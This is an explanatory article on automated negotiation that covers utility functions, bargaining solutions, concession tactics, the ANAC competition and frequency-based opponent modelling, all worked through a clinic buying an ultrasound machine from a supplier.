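# Opponent modelling and exploitative play in automated negotiation

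## How software agents negotiate and what they hide from each other

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer programs bargain with one another, usually on behalf of people or firms. Each program, called a negotiation agent, exchanges proposals with another agent until both accept the same deal or time runs out. Each agent has a private measure of how good any deal is. Opponent modelling means using the other side's offers to infer what that side values or how it will act next. An exploitative strategy uses these inferences to gain as much as possible from one opponent's predictable habits. The word "opponent" is only a convention, since a good model can also lead both sides to a better deal.

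The earliest work on negotiating programs dates from around 1980, and the first opponent models from about 1997. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) puts the field's output over the previous two decades at more than 2,000 papers. Programs are attractive partly because they can negotiate faster and more cheaply than people, and partly because they can search through far more possible deals. In an early application from British Telecom, when a customer asked for a quotation for a new network, the customer service division's agent needed another agent to check the customer's credit. It bargained with several candidates over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract.

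### Issues, offers and utilities

Suppose a clinic wants to buy an ultrasound machine from a supplier, and each side has an agent negotiate for it. The agents must settle three issues: the price (€20,000, €22,000 or €24,000), the delivery time (one week or six weeks) and the warranty (three years or one year). The options for each issue are called its values. An offer, or bid, fixes one value for every issue, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible offers. With ten issues and five values each, there would be almost ten million.

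Each agent ranks the offers with a utility function, a private rule that gives every deal a number, here between 0 and 1. Researchers most often assume an additive one:

u(ω) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(ωᵢ)

Here ω is the offer and ωᵢ is the value it sets for issue i. The function vᵢ scores that value between 0 and 1, and the weight wᵢ measures how much the issue matters. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the clinic gives price a weight of 0.5, delivery 0.4 and warranty 0.1, while the supplier gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. On every issue, each side's best option scores 1 for that side and 0 for the other. The middle price, €22,000, scores 0.5 for both. A machine at that price, delivered in a week with a one-year warranty, is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.65 to the clinic and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60 to the supplier.

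The additive form is compact because an agent needs only a weight for each issue and a score for each value. However, it cannot represent dependence between issues. For example, no set of weights could express that the clinic cared about a long warranty only when it paid the top price.

Each side also has a reservation value, the utility it receives if there is no deal. For example, the clinic might keep renting a machine, which is worth 0.3 to it, and the supplier might sell to a dealer, which is worth 0.2 to it. Neither should accept a deal worth less to it than its own reservation value. The twelve deals, both utility functions and both reservation values make up the scenario.

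| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Clinic | Supplier | Total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 1 week | 3 years | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | – |
| €20,000 | 1 week | 1 year | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.060 |
| €22,000 | 1 week | 3 years | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.045 |
| €22,000 | 1 week | 1 year | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.140 |
| €20,000 | 6 weeks | 3 years | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | – |
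| €24,000 | 1 week | 3 years | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.080 |
| €20,000 | 6 weeks | 1 year | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.040 |
| €24,000 | 1 week | 1 year | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.070 |
| €22,000 | 6 weeks | 3 years | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.010 |
| €22,000 | 6 weeks | 1 year | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | – |
| €24,000 | 6 weeks | 3 years | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |
| €24,000 | 6 weeks | 1 year | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

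(A dash marks a deal that leaves one side below its reservation value.)

### What counts as a good deal

Suppose the two agents are about to agree on €22,000, six weeks and three years. This compromise looks fair because the price is in the middle and each side gets what it wants on one of the other two issues. It gives the clinic 0.35 and the supplier 0.40. If they swap those two issues, so that the clinic gets fast delivery and the supplier gets the short warranty, the clinic rises to 0.65 and the supplier to 0.60. Both gain because each gives up the issue it cares less about.

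A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. Five of the twelve deals are efficient: the two extremes, and the three that combine one-week delivery with a one-year warranty. Only an outsider who knows both utility functions can plot the deals with one side's utility along each axis. In that plot, the efficient deals form the outer edge of the points, called the Pareto frontier.

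Efficiency does not settle who gets what along the frontier. The deal with the highest total utility is the one at €24,000 with fast delivery and a short warranty, which adds up to 1.30. It leaves the clinic only 0.10 above its reservation value, while the supplier gains 0.70. The Nash bargaining solution, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of both gains:

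(u_A(ω) − r_A) × (u_B(ω) − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the reservation values. A product shrinks fast when either factor is small, so this measure favours deals in which both sides do reasonably well. In the example it selects the middle price, with 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14.

Rescaling the numbers also affects the two measures differently. If the clinic's designer doubled every figure in its utility function, including the reservation value, the clinic would rank the deals as before. But the highest total would move to the €20,000 deal with fast delivery and a short warranty, which would now be worth 1.80 + 0.30 = 2.10. The Nash solution would stay the same, because every product would double.

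### Taking turns against a deadline

To reach one of these deals, the agents follow a protocol, the set of rules for who may do what and when. Two agents usually use the alternating offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. After a counteroffer, the turn passes back to the first agent. Aydoğan, Festen and Hindriks (2017) describe a version for three or more parties, in which agents take turns responding to the most recent offer with the same three moves. A session is one complete run between two agents, from the first offer to an agreement or a breakdown.

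In its basic form, the protocol allows no explanations, promises or threats, so during a session an agent can learn about its opponent only from the offers it receives and from its opponent's refusals. Baarslag and colleagues point out that two programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while two people may exchange as few as ten.

Without a deadline, neither side would have a reason to concede, and an agent could map the other's preferences by trying one proposal after another. If the deadline passes without agreement, each side gets its reservation value. Some scenarios add a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a deal by δᵗ, where t is the share of the session that has passed. With δ = 0.5, a deal worth 0.60 at the start is worth about 0.42 halfway through.

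### What each side keeps private

Both agents know the protocol, the issues, the possible values for each issue and usually the deadline. Each agent also knows its own utility function and reservation value, but not its opponent's issue weights, reservation value, planned rate of concession or rule for accepting offers. It may not even know whether any deal would be better for both than no deal.

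If both agents published their utility functions, a simple calculation would find the efficient deals. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, rejected that approach for competitive settings because it requires each side to disclose what it has reason to conceal. In the ultrasound scenario, a supplier that knew the clinic's weights and its reservation value of 0.3 could see how badly the clinic needs fast delivery and hold out for €24,000 with delivery in a week. That leaves the clinic with a utility of 0.40, barely better than renting. A clinic with the same knowledge of the supplier could insist on €20,000, one week and one year, which leaves the supplier with 0.30.

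Asking each side to declare its reservation value to a neutral mediator would not remove the problem. If the mediator applies the Nash solution to the reported values, the supplier gets 0.60 when both sides report honestly. If the supplier claims that its outside sale is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, the middle price yields a product of 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 and the high price yields 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040. The mediator therefore picks the high price, and the supplier gets 0.90.

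An agent needs to protect its plans as much as its preferences. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) explain in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that an agent that knows its opponent's acceptance strategy can look for its own best deal among those the opponent will accept. An agent that knows its opponent concedes easily has reason to demand more. But two agents that reveal nothing may well settle on €22,000, six weeks and three years, and never find the swap that would have helped them both. Opponent modelling partly solves this problem by drawing information from offers the agents have to make anyway.

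### How opponents concede

Most research on the subject describes opponents in a vocabulary that Faratin and colleagues set out in 1998. They called a rule for generating the next offer a tactic, and sorted tactics by what the rule responds to. A time-dependent tactic responds only to the clock. In the form that later researchers commonly use, the agent first computes a target utility for time t, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline:

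u(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min) × (1 − F(t)), with F(t) = k + (1 − k) × t^(1/e)

P_max and P_min are the top and bottom of the range the agent will cover, and k sets how far below the top it starts. The agent then offers a deal whose utility is as close as possible to the target. The exponent e controls how the target falls over time. When e is below 1, the agent concedes little until near the end, a tactic called Boulware. When e is 1 or more, the tactic is called Conceder, and the agent concedes sooner as e increases. The 1998 version applied the curve to each issue separately, so the price, for example, moved from the agent's best figure towards its worst.

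In this example, the supplier starts with a target of 1.00 (k = 0) and can concede down to its reservation value of 0.20. As a Boulware with e = 0.2, it still has a target of 0.98 halfway through the session and keeps asking for €24,000, six weeks and one year. Its target is 0.53 with a tenth of the session left, and falls to 0.20 by the end. A Conceder with e = 5 makes most of its concessions early. Its target drops to 0.50 after a tenth of the session and 0.30 by the halfway point, then falls slowly to 0.20. Halfway through, the Boulware supplier is demanding a deal worth nothing to the clinic, while the Conceder is offering one worth 0.75 or 0.90.

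The Hardliner is the extreme case because it makes the offer that is best for itself at the start, at half time and at the deadline. A clinic negotiating with a Hardliner supplier therefore receives only offers worth 0.00 to it. Unless the supplier accepts one of the clinic's offers, the session ends without a deal, and the clinic gets 0.30 and the supplier 0.20.

Behaviour-dependent tactics respond to what the opponent has done. The best known is tit-for-tat, which answers a concession with a concession. Faratin and colleagues presented it as a protection against exploitation for agents that are not under great pressure to agree, and gave three forms of it. Suppose price can take any value, the clinic has just raised its offer from €20,000 to €21,000, and the supplier's last demand was €24,000. In relative tit-for-tat, the supplier copies the proportional change, multiplying its demand by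 20,000/21,000 and asking for about €22,860. In the absolute form, it copies the amount and asks for €23,000, plus or minus a small random sum that keeps the two agents from getting stuck in a pattern. The averaged form works like the relative one but uses the opponent's change over several past offers, so a single odd move has less effect. An agent can't use any of these forms until the opponent has made enough offers to copy.

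Faratin and colleagues also described tactics that respond to resources other than time, such as the number of rival suppliers still in the market, and let an agent blend several tactics. If a time-based tactic gives an asking price of €23,600 and an imitative tactic gives €22,800, an agent that gives the time-based tactic three times the weight asks for €23,400. The weights can shift during the session, for instance from Boulware towards Conceder as the deadline approaches. An opponent that blends tactics in this way has no single value of e to estimate.

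Unlike all of these, the Random Walker makes random offers. Researchers use it as a baseline and as the extreme case of an unpredictable opponent.

### The parts of an agent

Designers commonly divide an agent into a bidding strategy, an acceptance strategy and an opponent model. The bidding strategy decides what to offer, as the tactics above do. The acceptance strategy decides whether to take the other side's latest offer. In the 1998 design, the agent accepts an offer that is worth more to it than the counteroffer it is about to send. It can therefore refuse a proposal early and accept the same one later. For example, an offer from the clinic of €22,000, one week and one year is worth 0.60 to the Boulware supplier. Halfway through the negotiation, the supplier refuses it because its own next demand is worth 1.00. When 95 per cent of the time has gone, its next demand would be worth only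 0.40, so it accepts.

The opponent model supplies the other two parts with estimates. One kind, the preference model, estimates the opponent's utility function, for example from the values the opponent keeps asking for. When the Boulware supplier has a tenth of the session left, its target is 0.53, and two deals are equally close to it, each worth 0.60 to the supplier. The first combines the middle price with a one-year warranty, the second combines the high price with a three-year warranty, and both include delivery in a week. The standard time-dependent tactic picks between them at random. But the first is worth 0.65 to the clinic and the second only 0.50, so a supplier with even a rough estimate of the clinic's weights would offer the first, which the clinic is more likely to accept.

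The other kind, the behaviour model, estimates how the opponent makes its offers and what it will accept. A clinic that recognised the supplier as a Boulware would know not to treat the supplier's firm offers halfway through the negotiation as final. The opponent model is also the one part that a designer can omit. A strategy called MiCRO has none, and matches each new offer from the opponent with the smallest concession it can make.

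### The competition

Since 2010 researchers have tested such agents against one another in a yearly tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), whose basic form is a round robin. In 2012, according to the University of Southampton, every agent met every other in every scenario, the organisers repeated the sessions to get statistically significant results, and the agent with the highest overall score won. Entrants start without knowing their opponents' preferences or strategies, and the rules change from year to year. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010 2015* lists deals that lose value over time as new in 2011, outside options as new in 2012, and negotiations among more than two parties as new in 2015. In the first three contests agents had to treat each session as unconnected with the last. The organisers let them store information between sessions in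 2013 but withdrew the option in 2014. The 2017 rules, in ANAC's *Eighth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*, again gave agents access to data from their past negotiations. The 2022 league asked for agents that could, in ANAC's description, learn from every previous encounter while the tournament was under way. The main contest is now the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), which ran in 2026 alongside a league for supply chains and another in which agents bargain with people (ANAC, 2026).

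## Why no strategy is best against every opponent

An agent in a tournament such as ANAC has to choose its moves without knowing its opponent's strategy. This sometimes makes a serious mistake unavoidable, as an example with two possible deals shows. Deal A gives the agent a utility of 0.9 and its opponent 0.3. Deal C gives the agent 0.3 and its opponent 0.9. Without a deal, both get 0. The opponent has demanded C from the start and has refused A every time the agent proposed it. The agent must now make the last offer before the deadline.

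### Two opponents that look the same

The opponent may be a Boulware that accepts A only on the last move, or a Hardliner that accepts only C. Both would accept C, and they behave identically until the last move. Let p be the probability that the opponent is the Boulware.

| Last offer | Against the Boulware | Against the Hardliner | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9p |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
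| The better one for each type | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6p |

Insisting on A is better when p is above 1/3, because 0.9p is then more than 0.3. An agent that knew its opponent's type would earn 0.9 with probability p and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.3 + 0.6p on average. Not knowing the type lowers the average payoff most when p = 1/3, where the informed agent averages 0.5 and the uninformed one averages 0.3 whichever offer it makes.

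A strategy is a rule that turns the history of the session into a next move, or into probabilities for several moves, so it treats two opponents that have produced the same history in the same way. If the best reply to one is A and the best reply to the other is C, every strategy does worse than the best possible result against at least one of them. Choosing at random only spreads the loss across both. An agent that offers A two times out of three averages 0.7 against the Boulware and 0.1 against the Hardliner, 0.2 below the best possible result in each case.

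A better opponent model would not help within the session either. Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two types only if one of them was more likely to produce it. Here both types were certain to do what the agent saw, so the agent reaches the last move with the same p it started with. It has to get p from another source, such as earlier sessions or knowledge of which opponents are common. The agent also cannot test the opponent first, because the only offer that would tell the types apart is A on the last move, and if the opponent refuses it there is no time left to offer C.

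Real opponents seldom match this perfectly, but they can come close for a long time. The Boulware supplier in the ultrasound example, with e = 0.2, repeats its opening demand until its target is closer to its second-best deal (worth 0.90) than to its best (worth 1.00). This takes 57 per cent of the session, or 87 per cent with e = 0.05. Until then, a Hardliner supplier would send exactly the same offers. In a scenario with thousands of finely graded deals, the first small concession would come much sooner.

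### Exploitation, equilibrium and the worst case

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one given opponent strategy. The best response to the Boulware ends with A, and the best response to the Hardliner ends with C. An exploitative strategy is a best response to what the agent believes about its opponent. In the example, the agent estimates p and insists on A if the estimate is above 1/3, so its result depends on the estimate. An agent that believes p is 0.6 when it is 0.1 earns an average of 0.09, although it could have had 0.30 for certain.

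A worst-case strategy, also called a maximin strategy, needs no estimate. For each strategy, the agent finds the lowest utility it could get against any possible opponent, then picks the strategy with the highest minimum. If the Boulware and the Hardliner are the only possible opponents, the agent offers C, which guarantees 0.3. It does so even when p is 0.95 and insisting on A would earn 0.855.

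Finding an equilibrium strategy means treating the opponent as a player that also chooses a strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. Suppose the opponent's designer chooses between the Boulware and the Hardliner. If the agent insists on A, the designer does better with the Boulware, which gets 0.3, than with the Hardliner, which gets nothing. Insisting on A is also the agent's best response to the Boulware, so this pair is an equilibrium. If the agent offers C instead, the Hardliner gets 0.9 and its designer has no reason to change it. The agent can do no better than C against a Hardliner, so that pair is also an equilibrium.

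The second equilibrium can arguably be dismissed. When A is on the table and time is about to run out, the opponent would lose 0.3 by refusing it, so a rational opponent would accept. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is a best response from every point the game could reach, including points never reached in play. Only insisting on A meets this requirement. But a Hardliner in a tournament will carry out its threat, because its designer fixed its rules in advance and it does not reconsider at the deadline.

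The agent can therefore act differently after the same history, depending on which approach it follows. At p = 0.1, it insists on A under the subgame-perfect equilibrium but offers C under the exploitative and worst-case strategies. At p = 0.6, it also insists on A under the exploitative strategy and offers C only under the worst-case strategy.

### When each side knows the other's preferences

Theory gives firmer answers when less is hidden. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash asked which deal two rational parties should reach if both utility functions are known. Nash did not model the exchange of offers. He set four conditions for a reasonable outcome:

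- No other deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Rescaling either side's utilities does not change the deal.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change it either.

Nash proved that only the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of gains, meets all four.

The proof allows the parties to agree on a lottery between deals. In the example above, A and C both have a product of 0.27, so the product cannot separate them. Nash's solution is a coin toss between the two, which gives each side 0.6 on average and a product of 0.36. Most negotiation protocols for agents do not allow lotteries. The solution also depends on which conditions it must satisfy. Vente and colleagues describe an alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which drops the condition about removed deals to guarantee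 that neither side loses when there is more to share.

Ariel Rubinstein added the bargaining process in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no deadline, but each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by a discount factor, δ₁ for the first player and δ₂ for the second. A player should accept an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and making its own proposal. Let x be the share the first player keeps when it proposes, and y the share the second player keeps when it proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to accept:

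1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, so x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both players' discount factors are 0.9, the first player keeps 0.53 of the pie. If the second player is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the first keeps 0.71. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. He also showed that when players instead pay a fixed cost for each round, the player with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the pie, even if the difference is tiny.

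In both versions with a unique outcome, the second player accepts the first offer because each player can work out in advance how the bargaining would go. In sessions between negotiation agents, neither agent has the information for this calculation, so they refuse offer after offer. An agent that applied Rubinstein's formula would have to guess δ₂ and assume that its opponent had done the same calculation.

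### What private values cost

The best-known result about bargaining with private values concerns the rules of trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other. The two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade would make sense.

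Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule for trading an object between a buyer and a seller can meet three seemingly reasonable requirements at once unless an outsider pays a subsidy. The first is that honest reporting is each side's best choice when the other is honest. The second is that nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part. The third is that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

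The revelation principle extends the theorem from rules that ask traders to report their values to alternating offers and every other protocol in which traders can refuse to take part. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a mediator could ask both traders for their values, calculate what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had the false value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

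When a buyer's and a seller's values are both equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible rule lets them trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.50 asks for 0.58, and a buyer with a value of 0.70 bids 0.55, so they do not trade. If both had named their true values, they would have traded at 0.60, and each would have gained 0.10.

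Under this best rule, 44 per cent of the trades that would benefit both sides do not take place. These are the least valuable trades, so only 16 per cent of the total gains are lost. Making trade fully efficient would require a subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average total gains from trade.

The theorem applies only when every value within each trader's range is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade and no others. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader however much money the trader already has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop that assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect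 the traders' utility too strongly. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

Negotiation agents are even further from this setting, because they often bargain over several issues without side payments and have no agreed probability distribution for each other's values. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the classical model from one asset to two, and even this "minimal departure" takes three numbers to describe each agent's private information. The ultrasound clinic needs four: two independent weights, the score for the middle price and the reservation value. The 1983 theorem therefore does not give the size of the loss in an ANAC scenario. It also does not tell an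 agent what to offer, but designers can take it as a warning that better bargaining rules alone may not eliminate failed deals when both sides protect their private information.

### The best order of offers

An agent can get direct advice on what to offer if it has a probability that the opponent will accept each deal. In 2015, Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, showed how to compute the best sequence of offers from these probabilities. If the agent sends offers with utilities U₁, U₂ and so on, and the opponent accepts them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

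p₁U₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂U₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃U₃ + …

minus any cost of a longer negotiation. Each term is the utility of one offer multiplied by the chance that the opponent refuses everything before it and then accepts.

Suppose the agent has time for two offers. One is worth 0.9 to it, and the opponent accepts that offer with probability 0.3. The other is worth 0.5, and the opponent accepts it with probability 0.8. If they reach no deal, the agent gets 0.

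- Ambitious offer first: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55
- Modest offer first: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.454

The order matters only if the opponent would have accepted either offer, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The agent then gets whichever offer it sends first, and the two differ in utility by 0.4, so the gap between the results is 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The same reasoning applies to any two neighbouring offers in a longer sequence. Once the agent has chosen its offers, it should therefore send them in decreasing order of its own utility, whatever the acceptance probabilities. Baarslag and colleagues call this the Concession Lemma.

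The agent still has to choose which offers to include. The twelve ultrasound deals can be put in 479 million different orders, so checking every sequence soon becomes impossible. The Greedy Concession Algorithm instead builds a set of offers, starting with the one that would be best if there were time for only one. It then repeatedly adds whichever offer raises the expected utility most, until time runs out or another round would deduct more utility than it adds. In the example, it picks the modest offer first (0.40 against 0.27), then adds the ambitious one, which the agent sends before the modest one. Baarslag and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the best sequence if the utility deducted for each extra round is at least as large as for the one before.

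The method also applies to dividing a pie when the opponent accepts the agent's demand for a share x with probability 1 − x. With one offer left, the agent should ask for 0.50. With two left, it should ask for about 0.63 and then 0.50. For four offers, the formula for the continuous version gives about 0.74, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50. The concessions get larger towards the deadline, so an agent with these beliefs behaves like a mild Boulware, but by solving an explicit problem rather than following a rule of thumb.

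A reservation value makes bolder offers more attractive, because the agent loses less if the opponent refuses. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) adds this value to the formula as the result when the opponent refuses every offer, and proves that a similar step-by-step algorithm is still optimal. In the paper's example, Bo can suggest one restaurant to a friend. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo, and the friend accepts it with probability 0.9. Sushi is worth 0.9, and the friend accepts it with probability 0.2. Without a backup plan, fast food is the better suggestion, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29. The same applies to deals A and C. If ending without a deal were worth 0.2 to the agent, it should insist on A whenever p is above 1/7, instead of 1/3.

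All of this depends on acceptance probabilities that a real agent has to estimate, and on two further assumptions. One is that an opponent's refusal of one offer does not change the probability that it will accept another. Suppose that 30 per cent of opponents would accept both offers in the example, 50 per cent only the modest one, and 20 per cent neither. Taken separately, the ambitious offer still has a 0.3 probability of acceptance and the modest one 0.8. But an opponent that has refused the ambitious offer accepts the modest one with a probability of only 0.71, so the best sequence earns 0.52 instead of 0.55. To account for this, Baarslag and colleagues update the probabilities after each exchange and compute a new sequence. Each computation still treats the current probabilities as fixed, so it leaves out the value of what the opponent's reply might reveal.

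The other assumption is that the chance of acceptance does not depend on when the agent makes the offer. The Boulware opponent in the opening example violates this assumption by refusing A until the last moment. Researchers can instead derive a strategy for a particular kind of opponent. *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, by Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, does this for specific classes of acceptance strategies. Such a strategy is optimal against opponents in its class, but the agent still has to know or guess that its opponent belongs to that class.

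### Why equilibrium play protects less than in poker

An equilibrium strategy may look safe for an agent that cannot identify its opponent, as it is in two-player poker. Poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees an average of zero. In two-player poker without a house fee, a player with an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players regularly swap seats, and the opponent's mistakes can only help. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, the player's strategy from any of them gives the same guarantee.

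Bargaining is not zero-sum, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. This usually creates many equilibria. Suppose two agents each demand a share of a pie, and each gets its demand if the two add up to no more than 1 and nothing otherwise. Demands of 0.7 and 0.3 form an equilibrium, since asking for more would lose the deal and asking for less would give something away. So do 0.4 and 0.6, and every other pair that adds up to 1. If the first agent plays the first of these equilibria and the second agent plays the other, they demand 0.7 and 0.6 and get nothing. Each has played an equilibrium strategy, but it was the best response to a demand the other did not make. Insisting on A against a Hardliner fails in the same way.

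The worst-case guarantee is also weaker. Offering C guaranteed 0.3 only because both possible opponents would accept it. An agent cannot force anyone to agree, so against an opponent that might refuse everything, it can guarantee only its reservation value, which it could have had without negotiating. In poker, preparing for the worst makes sense because whatever hurts one player helps the other. In negotiation, an opponent that refuses every deal usually hurts itself too, so few opponents have reason to do it, and an agent that plans only for this case gives up profitable deals.

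Equilibrium analysis can still produce strong agents in some settings. de Jonge (2022), in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, reports a proof that MiCRO, which does not model its opponent, is game-theoretically optimal in certain types of scenario under mild assumptions about the opponents. But de Jonge also notes that MiCRO, though hard to exploit, cannot exploit weaker opponents.

### Opponents that learn

So far p has been fixed. If opponents also learn, p can depend on what the agent does, because the agent's rule for recognising Hardliners can give an opponent a reason to become one. Suppose the agent meets the same opponent in ten sessions. It insists on A at first, but once the opponent has let one deadline pass without agreeing, it offers C in every later session. An opponent that always gives way at the last moment gets 0.3 in each session, or 3.0 in total. An opponent that has learned the agent's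 rule can refuse A in the first session and then get 0.9 in each of the other nine, or 8.1 in total.

A strategy's average score against today's opponents may not last. Vente and colleagues point out that highly specialised agents can get very good results but become easy to exploit if they cannot adapt and their opponents know their strategy. Users, however, want an agent whose behaviour they can predict, so the ideal agent would be predictable only to its user. Researchers test robustness by repeatedly simulating many negotiations among a set of agents and letting the agents switch strategies according to the results. A strategy that profits from weak opponents may spread at first, then lose its advantage as those opponents switch strategies.

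## The case for estimating what the opponent wants

An agent that cannot tell a Boulware from a Hardliner may still be able to learn what either wants. An opponent's utility function normally stays fixed during a session, and each offer gives some evidence about it. The agent can use this evidence to choose the offer that suits the opponent best from those equally good for itself, as in the supplier's choice between two deals worth 0.60.

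### Choosing among equally good offers

Suppose the ultrasound clinic wants its next offer to be worth 0.50 to itself. Two deals qualify. One is €20,000, six weeks and one year, which is worth 0.40 to the supplier. The other is €24,000, one week and three years, which is worth 0.60 to the supplier. With a model of the supplier's preferences, the clinic would send the second without giving up any value.

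The better choice also brings agreement sooner. The Boulware supplier with e = 0.2 would accept the second deal after 91 per cent of the session, but the first only after 96 per cent.

Without a model, an agent can even make a concession that hurts both sides. If the clinic offers deals in order of its own preference, it moves from €22,000, one week and one year (utility 0.65 for the clinic) to €20,000, six weeks and three years (0.60). The supplier's utility drops from 0.60 to 0.10. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) calls this an unfortunate step. Its agents avoid it by first looking for another offer with the same utility for themselves and a higher estimated utility for the opponent. They lower their own target only when they find none.

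The same knowledge lets an agent work out the least it must give away. Suppose the clinic believes the supplier will accept any deal that the supplier values at 0.60 or more. Six of the twelve deals qualify, and their value to the clinic ranges from 0.00 to 0.65. Because the clinic knows the supplier's utility function, it can identify these six and ask for the one worth 0.65 to itself. If it then learns that the supplier would settle for 0.30, it can hold out for the deal worth 0.90. With a preference model, an agent can turn an estimate of the opponent's limit into a specific demand, so the model is useful for exploitation as well as for finding efficient deals.

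Designers also use estimates of the opponent's utility in other ways. *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents* (Baarslag, 2016) describes agents that maximise a weighted combination of both sides' utilities and agents that estimate where the Nash solution lies. Because the estimates may be wrong, some agents choose from the several offers that look best for the opponent instead of always sending the top one. *ChargingBoul* (2025) presents a recent competition agent that uses these estimates to decide when to concede late in a session.

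### Counting what the opponent asks for

The frequency model is the simplest preference model in common use. It is based on the idea that an opponent probably likes the values it offers often and probably cares about the issues on which it seldom changes its position. *Agent Smith* (van Galen Last, 2012) describes a 2010 competition entrant with a model of this type. The best-known version comes from HardHeaded, which won the 2011 competition. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) explains how that version works.

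The model scores each value by counting how often it has appeared in the opponent's offers and dividing by the count of the most frequent value for that issue. It starts by weighting all issues as equally important. It then compares each offer with the opponent's previous one, raises the weight of every issue whose value has not changed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the supplier makes the five offers below, and the clinic adds 0.1 to an issue's weight each time an offer leaves that issue unchanged. The last three columns show the clinic's estimated weights after each offer.

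| Offer | Worth to supplier | Unchanged issues | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €24,000, 6 weeks, 1 year | 1.00 | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| €24,000, 1 week, 1 year | 0.90 | Price, warranty | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| €24,000, 6 weeks, 3 years | 0.70 | Price | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| €24,000, 1 week, 3 years | 0.60 | Price, warranty | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| €22,000, 1 week, 1 year | 0.60 | Delivery | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
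| True weights | | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The estimated weights are too close together, but their order is correct from the third offer on. The fifth offer makes the estimates less accurate, because the supplier finally concedes on price and the model then lowers its estimate of how much price matters.

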